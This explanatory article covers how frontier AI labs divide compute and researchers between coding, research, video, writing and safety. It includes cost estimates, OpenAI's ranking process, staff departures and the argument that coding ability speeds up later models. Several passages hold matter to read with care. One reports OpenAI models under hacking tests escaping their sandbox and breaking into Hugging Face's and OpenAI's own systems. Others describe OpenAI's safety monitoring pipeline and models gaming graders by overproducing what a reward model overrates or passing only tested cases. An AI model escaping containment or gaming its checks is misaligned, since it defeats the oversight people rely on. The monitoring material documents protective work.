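# How AI labs divide compute and researchers between coding, science and other model work, and how those choices are judged afterwards

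## What a lab divides up, and between which kinds of work

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a meeting of developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2 after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He stood by the decision and attributed the result to limited capacity, saying "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

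OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Its main American rivals are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was Elon Musk's xAI until it became part of SpaceX. All of them have more promising projects than they can run at once. During 2025 and 2026, several labs moved effort towards coding and scientific research and away from writing, video and other work. Customers pay well for coding, which might be reason enough for the shift. Another possible reason is that a model that is good at coding and research helps to build the next model sooner. If so, a lab that favours coding today is also investing in everything its later models do, including writing. The strength of this argument depends partly on what the labs are short of.

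### Compute and people

A lab's compute is the computing power it can use, which people count in chips, chip-hours or money. The usual unit is the H100, a processor that Nvidia sells for data centres. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders can only guess how much of Google's compute goes to its lab.

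With a million H100-equivalents, a lab could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. OpenAI's total compute grew about seventeenfold in two years. Compute is still scarce, mostly because its uses have grown faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays a rough estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce, grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

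Money does not quickly get a lab more compute, and Anthropic is the clearest case. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the company's October filing to sell shares, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. An analysis of lending in Epoch AI's collection *The finances of AI* similarly finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

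A lab with enough money still cannot get a finished data centre immediately. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar wrote that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while models and customer demand change much faster. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said this was still too little to meet full demand, partly because some of the money pays for leases and power that will only help later.

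A lab that needs compute quickly can outbid others for existing chips, though this doesn't increase the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of its second. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

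The long contracts also make it hard for a lab to cut its spending. An earlier draft of Anthropic's filing, which leaked in September, listed $518 billion of planned compute spending over a decade. Reuters found that 80% of that sum is in contracts that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay for even if the machines are idle, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). A lab's total compute is therefore largely settled for the next year or so, but its managers can still change how it is divided.

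Researchers are the other scarce input, and payroll is a poor guide to how scarce they are. In the accounts that Epoch AI compiled for two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost only a third to two fifths as much as research compute. Labs can afford more people than they have, but few people have trained a model at the frontier, most of those already work for a competitor, and a new hire needs chips to experiment on. Doubling a team that shares a fixed pool of chips halves what each member has to work with. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta set out to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally courted top researchers with offers of enormous pay and a promise that the new lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". A lab that runs short of compute can therefore expect to have trouble keeping its researchers.

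### How a model comes together, and where the choices enter

Labs build a model in stages, and an ability can improve or get worse at each one. The order varies between labs, and they often return to earlier stages.

In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment, or token, in an immense collection of text, often with images and audio mixed in. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The lab must choose the mixture of data. If it has compute for a fixed number of tokens and raises the share of program code from 10% to 20%, it has to reduce something else, such as novels or forum conversations. The model's ability with the reduced material doesn't fall in proportion, since training on one kind of text can help with another. Researchers use a good deal of compute testing candidate mixtures on small models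 first.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The lab gives the model tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For example, if the task is to fix a software bug, the model reads the code and writes a correction. A program then runs the software's tests and scores the attempt 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A lab can repeat this millions of times without human supervision. Bug fixes with tests and mathematics problems with known answers are checkable tasks, meaning that a program can grade the answers reliably.

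If the task is a short story instead, no program can reliably tell a good one from a dull one. The lab can pay people to compare stories, but people are slow and they disagree. It can also train a second model to predict which story people would prefer, and use it as the grader. The model in training then tends to learn to produce whatever the grader overrates, such as length, flattery or a certain kind of polished ending. A chip-hour spent on code gives a cleaner signal than one spent on fiction, and that alone would tilt a lab towards coding before anyone had made a strategic decision. Tests for code still miss some faults. A model can write a patch that handles only the tested cases, or code that passes but that no colleague would want to maintain.

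Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model has to generate each attempt before it can be scored. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and considerably less in reinforcement learning. A coding task that runs for hours therefore takes a lot of chip time to train on, even if the result can be scored clearly.

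Tuning after pretraining shapes the model's tone, the layout of its answers and which requests it refuses. Labs collect example answers and comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the model on them. Compared with pretraining, this tends to need few chips and a lot of careful human attention. At this stage, teams working on writing, conversation and safety compete for staff more than for compute.

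Alongside its other work, a lab tests intermediate versions of the model and keeps the one that does best on the tests its staff chose to build. If forty of those tests measure coding and two measure prose, a version with better code and worse prose will usually be kept, even if nobody decided against prose.

Then the lab serves the model. Inference, which means running a trained model, goes on inside the lab as well, but serving customers takes a large and growing part of it. A chip that is answering a customer is not training anything. Even here managers choose between abilities, for instance when they cap how much video each user may generate or let coding agents work longer on each request. (A coding agent is a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision.)

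### Coding, research and the rest

Coding work covers whatever makes a model better at writing and fixing software, including the code in its pretraining data, practice tasks with tests, and the training of coding agents.

Research and science ability is harder to define. It includes solving mathematics problems, reading papers, planning and analysing experiments, and judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, but it may stay unclear for months or years whether an experiment was the right one to run, so labs have much less to train this research judgement on. AI research overlaps heavily with coding because most of its experiments are programs, so improving a model at one will often improve it somewhat at the other.

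Other model work means writing, conversation, images, video, voice and safety. Safety fits the list badly because it includes both traits of the model, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and research into how to test and oversee models. That research needs compute and good coding agents, as other research does.

How a lab can cut back on an ability depends on whether that ability has its own model. Video usually does, with separate data, a separate training run and often a separate team, so a lab that cancels its video model frees an identifiable block of chips. Writing shares a model with coding, so a lab can't free up chips by cancelling it. The lab can only give writing fewer practice tasks, fewer tests and less of its best people's time, which makes neglect easy to start and hard to spot from outside.

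### Where the compute goes

The best public figures, from Epoch AI, divide compute by stage of work. Research compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, including for experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models generate) and training. It excludes inference for users.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | no estimate |
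| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million |

OpenAI's row is based on investor documents that journalists at The Information and The New York Times described. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research charge spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added it to training to get $5 billion. A three-year spread would have given $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The figures are still plausible as a rough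 picture, because OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and lost a great deal of money, which fits compute spending of around $6 billion.

Anthropic's row is less reliable, and one or more of its entries is probably too low. Epoch AI built the row from press reports of the company's own projections, which implied total spending of $9.7 billion in 2025. Deutscher later reported that the leaked filing showed an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, which implies spending of about $12.6 billion.

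As labs have gained customers, the share of compute that goes to serving them has grown. In 2024 OpenAI used more than twice as much compute for research as for serving users. In 2025 the two were about even, by Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. OpenAI plans to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent the year before, so its research compute can grow a lot even if research gets a smaller share.

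Within research compute, the final training run, the one that produces a released model, takes surprisingly little. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, ideas that did not work out, and models that never came out at all. For the two Chinese companies the research total comes from the documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the number of arithmetic operations behind each released model and turned it into money:

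cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model with 10^24 operations, on chips that peak at about 10^15 operations per second but average a quarter of that, takes around 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this costs a little over $2 million. Nobody outside the labs knows the true utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and reported the median result. They also matched each period's spending to models released three months later, to allow for the delay between training and launch.

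For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI instead estimated the run's cost from the cluster, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 9.6% figure is clearly imprecise. The finding that final runs account for a minority of spending seems much more reliable, because it held at three companies of very different size. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they make up a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending measured here.

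Labs do not publish how they divide compute between abilities, and the split cannot be worked out from these figures. The closest evidence is on video, because it has its own models. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent about $18 million (with a range from $5 million to $51 million) on the final run of its video model Hailuo 02, some 40% of its spending on final runs. They find the estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue, but that reasoning rests on a guess about how firms behave, not a measurement. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model of the time, Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the operations used differ by a factor of a hundred. There are no comparable estimates for writing and coding within a single model, so a claim that a lab "moved 20% of its compute to coding" either comes from an insider or is made up.

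### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best alternative use of the same compute or staff. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips free for a month, which would rent for about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its managers expect a coding project to be worth $60 million, a writing project $45 million and a video project $30 million, and each project needs all the chips. The opportunity cost of choosing coding is then $45 million, the value of the writing project. The value of the video project isn't added, because the chips could have done only one of the other two. Coding is still the best choice, since it is expected to be worth $15 million more than writing.

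If the lab could have rented another 10,000 chips the same week, it would have run the writing project too, and choosing coding would have cost it only the extra $14 million in rent. Anything it lost beyond that came from the shortage of chips. A shortage of researchers has the same effect. If both projects need the same six researchers, extra chips will not let the lab run both.

Sometimes the best alternative use of a lab's compute is outside the lab. Once Anthropic was willing to pay up to $15 billion a year for Memphis, xAI could no longer treat training its own models there as cheap just because it already owned the machines. The alternative a lab gives up usually has no such price. In the invented example, the lab can eventually check its $60 million forecast for the coding project against the result, but it can't check its $45 million forecast for the writing project because it never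 ran that project.

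## How compute and researchers are assigned inside a lab

At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki make many of these forecasts. Every one to two months, they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen described the routine in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), when the company had about 500 researchers. He said the way they allocate compute also shows staff what the priorities are. Some researchers try to get around the ranking with backroom deals for chips. Greg Brockman said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about allocation.

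### From a request to a large run

A researcher who wants to run a small test of a new training data mixture that might make models better at long coding tasks may only have to convince her manager. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said OpenAI now gives large blocks of compute to roughly three to five big bets from each research organisation, and leaves managers flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in. The organisations cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment together with post-training. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) described an earlier version, in which OpenAI reassessed budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between.

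At this point there is hardly any evidence about the idea, so the manager mostly has to judge it by how plausible it sounds and what the researcher has done before.

The researcher uses her first chips to train pairs of small models, one with the new mixture and one without, and compares their scores. A small difference could be luck, so she repeats some runs with different random starting points. If she finds no improvement, she and her manager can drop the idea without asking anyone, because the tests used very little compute.

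If the new mixture does better, she needs to know whether that would hold in a much larger model. Labs test this by training models of several sizes and extending the trend. In this invented example, the new mixture's error starts lower but falls by only 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 10% for the old mixture.

| Compute used | Error, old mixture | Error, new mixture |
|---|---|---|
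| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.740 |

The new mixture scores better than the old one in all three smaller tests but worse at full size. A manager who looked only at the scores from runs of up to 100 units would approve it, while one who looked at how its lead shrank as the runs grew probably would not. Testing both mixtures at the three smaller sizes takes 222 units of compute, compared with 1,000 for a single full-size run.

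Real results are noisier than this, but labs are willing to extrapolate because error has fallen so regularly as models have grown, across almost ten orders of magnitude by Chen's account. Anthropic has a team for extrapolation problems, called Science of Scaling. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team exists partly to reduce uncertainty before the lab uses the compute. A smooth fall in average error doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at a particular job, so researchers also need tests of the abilities they care about. Chen favours separating the people who write those tests from the people who improve the models, so that nobody has a reason to write easy tests.

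The larger tests need more chips than a manager's pool is likely to hold, so the request goes up to the head of the organisation or into the ranking. If a test succeeds, the change still has to get into a main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps involved: designing the improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merging it into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Coding agents now do a lot of this work, but people still choose which results to pursue and what to scale up.

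A project can also end without failing any test. Chen said the hardest decisions involve telling a team that OpenAI "just can't fund" its work right now. The team may have a good curve but rank below teams with better curves or teams that the leadership finds more exciting.

The leadership's convictions matter a great deal, because the evidence for a really new idea is usually weak when it first needs a lot of compute. Chen's example is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining followed by tuning was going well at the time, and people inside OpenAI asked why the company should do anything else. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, were among those who pushed for reasoning anyway, and the work led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chen also said that many parts of the research roadmap began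 with one researcher who had strong evidence for something nobody senior was promoting. Chen helps choose which projects to back, and his examples are all successes, so they don't show how often leaders back the wrong project out of conviction.

### Competing with paying customers

Before Google DeepMind can divide compute among its projects, it has to compete with Google's search and cloud businesses for the company's own processors, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but that their AI labs get substantially less.

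The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that Google's AI researchers sometimes feel they are losing out to paying customers. Within DeepMind, access to compute affects which projects people pursue, how fast they work and which leaders they align themselves with. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that someone with a speculative project is in a tough position when competing with a customer who brings in revenue. Google responded that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute.

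According to the site ARPU, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spends an hour a week reviewing how much compute each team uses, and the company has had to pause some internal research. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* treats the departure of Ioannis Antonoglou, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, as one sign of the strain. Both outlets rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they corroborate each other less than two separate investigations would.

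Google's cloud division can calculate how much revenue the company would lose by giving a thousand TPUs to research for a month, but the research team can only guess what it might discover with them. To keep customers from always taking priority, a company can reserve some compute for research before comparing the two uses. Anthropic reportedly meets daily to move compute between uses but keeps a minimum for model development.

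### Refusals and departures at OpenAI

The most detailed account of refused requests comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to ten current and former OpenAI employees in early 2026. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Multiple people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models had often been refused credits in the preceding months, or had received too few to validate their research.

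A compute grant that is too small can be as bad as a refusal. In the data-mixture example, a researcher with only enough compute for the smallest test gets one pair of scores and no trend. She can't show that her idea holds up at scale, so when she asks for more compute, managers can truthfully say that the evidence is thin. Language-model projects have less trouble with this because they can reuse code, tests and earlier results from the main model.

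According to the same article, staff working on the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected because executives thought their work mattered less to ChatGPT. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks.

The best-known departure was that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, who left OpenAI in January 2026. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) recounts that he joined in 2019, when the company had about thirty employees, and worked on the reasoning models from their early days. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off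 with Pachocki.

Other people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. If so, the refusal was a judgement about research, and commercial pressure may have had little to do with it. It is hard to tell the two motives apart from outside, because an executive who needs a better ChatGPT next quarter and one who believes in language models will turn down the same requests. Tworek's case also suggests that past success doesn't guarantee compute for the next idea, even for someone who worked on the company's last big bet.

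The article names two other people who left because of the change in strategy, but their complaints were not mainly about compute. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic after OpenAI asked her to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, a mission two people called "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. The evidence that a shortage of compute drives out senior staff is therefore one good case and some anonymous complaints.

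Chen rejected the whole description. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that come from researchers themselves. Two months earlier, he had told Core Memory that exploration takes more compute than training the finished model. This is believable, given Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

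But it doesn't answer the complaint. A new method for training language models counts as foundational research, and hundreds of small language-model projects might too. OpenAI could spend most of its compute on such work and still refuse nearly everyone who wanted to try something else. Chen didn't say what share of compute goes to research outside language models, which is the figure needed to settle the question.

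### A ranked list and a shared base

In April 2026 Brockman explained the narrower focus to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had ranked the possible uses of its models, with a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems at the top. Brockman said the company would not have enough compute even for those two, so it could not get to all the others, such as creative expression and entertainment.

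His opinion strongly influences these decisions. By August he was running OpenAI's products day to day, including the coding agent Codex and the enterprise and consumer businesses, according to *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*.

A ranking puts the uses of compute in order but doesn't set how much each should get. If the top two could use every chip, following the ranking strictly would leave none for the third. That would be a mistake if the last thousand chips given to the personal assistant improved it only slightly and the first thousand given to something else would do a lot more. Managers therefore need to compare what the next chips would add to each project, which is harder than ranking the projects. The flexible pools that Chen described leave some room for this.

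Brockman's second argument is about how much the projects share. He described OpenAI's technology as a tree, with the GPT models on one branch and Sora on another because engineers build it very differently. Keeping both branches going is hard when compute is short. Speech and image generation can stay because they use the GPT architecture.

Sharing a base model can save a lot of compute. Suppose training a base model takes 100 units of compute and adapting it to a new use takes 10. Three uses then need 130 units if they share a base and 330 if each has its own. With a shared base, an improvement in pretraining can also help all three uses. In September, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that a company as short of compute as OpenAI has to prune and pick areas that reinforce each other. He called the decision to cancel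 Sora painful.

Sharing a base model does less to reduce the compute needed to serve users. A feature can take little compute to develop and still need many chips once millions of people use it. For example, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that Brockman has said demand for image generation and other products makes it hard for OpenAI to invest in research.

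The other drawback is that the bets tend to fail together. If language models turn out to be bad at something important, such as learning continually, every product on the GPT branch will have the same weakness, and the lab will have few people working on an alternative. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman said it absolutely might, but argued that a company has to make a bet. OpenAI has kept a small hedge by continuing the research behind Sora for use in robotics.

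### How quickly chips and people can move

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to move a lot of compute quickly, and it published some figures on what happened. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that training used to run code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

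On August 7, preliminary evidence emerged that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra only in the company's most secure environments, and many experiments couldn't meet the new standard immediately.

In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to *Research acceleration*. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages are enough to work out the starting split. If A is the compute that Astra had before the change and B is what the other models had, then

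0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and B is about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 chips in use, around 25 were working on Astra and 75 on other models. Astra lost about 15 of its 25, the other models gained about 13, and the total fell by only about 2%.

Within a week, researchers had found other uses for nearly all of the chips. OpenAI concluded that compute stays "valuable and flexible" when new controls take effect. That seems right for this case, but these chips were easy to reassign. The figures cover a selected set of reinforcement learning workloads, so the chips moved between models that did similar work with similar software. Moving them from coding to video would have been harder. Astra's compute had also been cut once already, and most of its experiments from July 20 to August 6 were tests of the new safety and security measures. The figures also show only that the chips were busy. If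 researchers had passed over the replacement experiments the week before, those experiments were presumably worth less to the lab.

In the earlier shutdown, on July 20, OpenAI restricted the whole training environment, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply and stayed low while teams rebuilt their workflows. The chips were still available, but few experiments were ready to run under the new rules. In August, by contrast, the restrictions applied mainly to Astra, so researchers had plenty of other work to switch to. Labs seem to reassign chips quickly when they have approved projects with working code, and it takes people to get those projects ready.

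People take much longer to redirect. Chen said in December 2025 that he and Pachocki had spent half a year rebuilding OpenAI's strength in pretraining, including putting together a new team. Coding took about as long. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been good at programming competitions but behind on real companies' messy code. It got serious about this around the middle of 2025, with a team that looked for the gaps and built training data and practice environments to fill them. By April 2026 he thought OpenAI had caught up. These periods include the work the teams did after they formed, so they aren't exactly comparable with the week in August, but the difference is large.

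A manager can reassign a researcher in an afternoon, but the researcher may then be less productive for months. A specialist in video models who moves to coding, for example, has to learn a new codebase and which experiments are worth running. Chen said it usually takes six months to a year to see which new researchers will have the most impact. Managers may face some of the same uncertainty when an experienced researcher changes field.

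Researchers can also refuse to be reassigned. OpenAI can move chips from one project to the next, but a researcher like Tworek may leave when he loses his chips, and the lab then loses what he knows. A lab that returns to an abandoned field after two years can rent the compute again, but it may have to rebuild the team from nothing.

### Safety as a competing claim

Safety research has had particular trouble getting compute through the ordinary process because its benefits may come years later and it often isn't tied to a product. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. To protect the team's research, OpenAI publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

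The team never got close to this, according to six people who spoke to Kahn. Its compute came from the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including chief technology officer Mira Murati took part in the decisions. The team did publish one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, assigning its members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike made his statement under his own name, which makes the central claim hard to doubt.

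Nobody had defined the promise, which was part of the problem. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large allocation at the end, so executives could refuse any single request without clearly breaking their word. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's total compute later grows tenfold, a fifth of the original amount is 2% of the new total.

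The team had also depended on Sutskever to argue for it. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough influence to get it compute. He stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and most of the sources thought the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) also gives a figure of roughly 20%, but this is the company's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring system uses relative to the inference it monitors. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff,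 who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The 20% overhead for safety monitoring applies only to monitored inference, so it is a much smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. If monitored inference made up 30% of that total, the overhead would be 6%. The monitoring rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, they cover all inference with tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute, so the cost falls on its own budget.

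Monitoring has one big advantage over Superalignment in getting compute, because it is a condition of running the experiment. A team that wants to train a capable model with tools must also provide compute for monitoring. Nobody has to persuade an executive each quarter, and the amount grows automatically as the lab does more risky work. The Superalignment team had to request every increase, in competition with the projects that executives most wanted to finish.

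Safety research can't work this way, because no training run needs it to start. It still has to compete for chips and people, though OpenAI gave it some priority in August by moving safety and alignment experiments into the new secure environments first. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" behind Astra went into safety and alignment, but he didn't give a number.

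## Why coding and research ability might speed up later models

The acceleration argument for putting coding first is that the other work gets its lost chips and people back with interest, because researchers build every later model faster. The mathematician I. J. Good had a more extreme version of the idea in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". The case for favouring coding needs much less than an explosion. It has four steps:

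1. A lab moves compute and researchers into coding ability, and its model gets better at writing and fixing software. This assumes that the lab would not have got an equally good tool anyway, for example by buying one.
2. Researchers use the model to build and test ideas faster. This assumes that building and testing take up a large part of research time, and that there are chips for the extra experiments.
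3. More good ideas reach the next model. This assumes that the extra ideas are nearly as good as the ones researchers would have tried first, and that people can check and merge them quickly enough.
4. The next model is better at coding and research too, so it helps more with the one after it. This assumes that good ideas don't get harder to find faster than the models improve.

A lab can come out ahead without the fourth step, since a single speed-up that lasts may repay the effort.

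Some researchers doubt that better coding and research ability will speed up later models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Erdil and Barnett, who argued in 2025 that automating AI research alone probably won't speed up AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experts as divided and says it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. If so, researchers with a fast coding model may just end up with more ideas that they can't judge yet.

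### How OpenAI and Anthropic put it

Brockman told Kantrowitz that AI is in an early phase of takeoff, partly "because we can use the AI to make the AI better". He expects OpenAI's planned automated researcher to massively speed up the production of models. OpenAI was more cautious in its September post on research acceleration, where it said it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

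In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems. This gives him another reason to want research ability, which would hold even if the faster research never made up for lost work on writing or video.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the argument at greatest length in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They concede that Claude, Anthropic's model, is much worse at choosing goals than at reaching them. But they think this matters less than it seems to, because big new ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. They conclude that progress will still compound even if Claude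 never learns to pick good problems, because each person can direct far more work than before.

A researcher who directs ten times as many experiments gets ten times the benefit only if she can make sense of the results. Favaro and Clark themselves report that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff have far more new ideas than Anthropic can pursue. Directing more work also speeds up research only once, and the gain would compound only if each new model sped it up again.

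In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were speeding up the work as a whole by maybe 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He compared this to a snowball and said that removing whatever still blocks this feedback loop was one of Anthropic's biggest priorities. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that one generation of AI may be building the next by itself in only a year or two.

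All of these people work for companies that sell coding models, and none of them compared the gain with what the same chips and researchers could have produced on other work.

### Four routes to a better next model

A coding model can help its successor in four ways, and only some of them require it to be any good at science.

The most obvious way coding ability could speed up later models is by making implementation faster. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The task required persistence and a good knowledge of software, but no judgment about which research was worth doing.

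Choosing better experiments depends on scientific ability rather than coding ability. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a month and five of them succeed. A model that doubles the rate of coding would let the lab run 200 experiments and might produce ten successes, but the lab would need twice the chips. A model that can predict which half of the original 100 are hopeless would let the lab get the same five successes with half the chips. The second model could easily be worth more to a lab that is short of compute.

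It is also much further off. High-level planning is still a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own, though it says progress may not depend on the skills it tested.

The third route is revenue, since a lab can sell its coding model and spend the money on compute. This works even if its own researchers never use the model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. By his figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

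Revenue from coding products takes a long time to turn into compute for later models, because a lab has to order its data centres far in advance. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending more cautiously than the largest cloud companies. Revenue is also a weak argument for coding in particular, because a popular video product would pay for chips too. Coding has an advantage only if it earns more per chip used to serve it.

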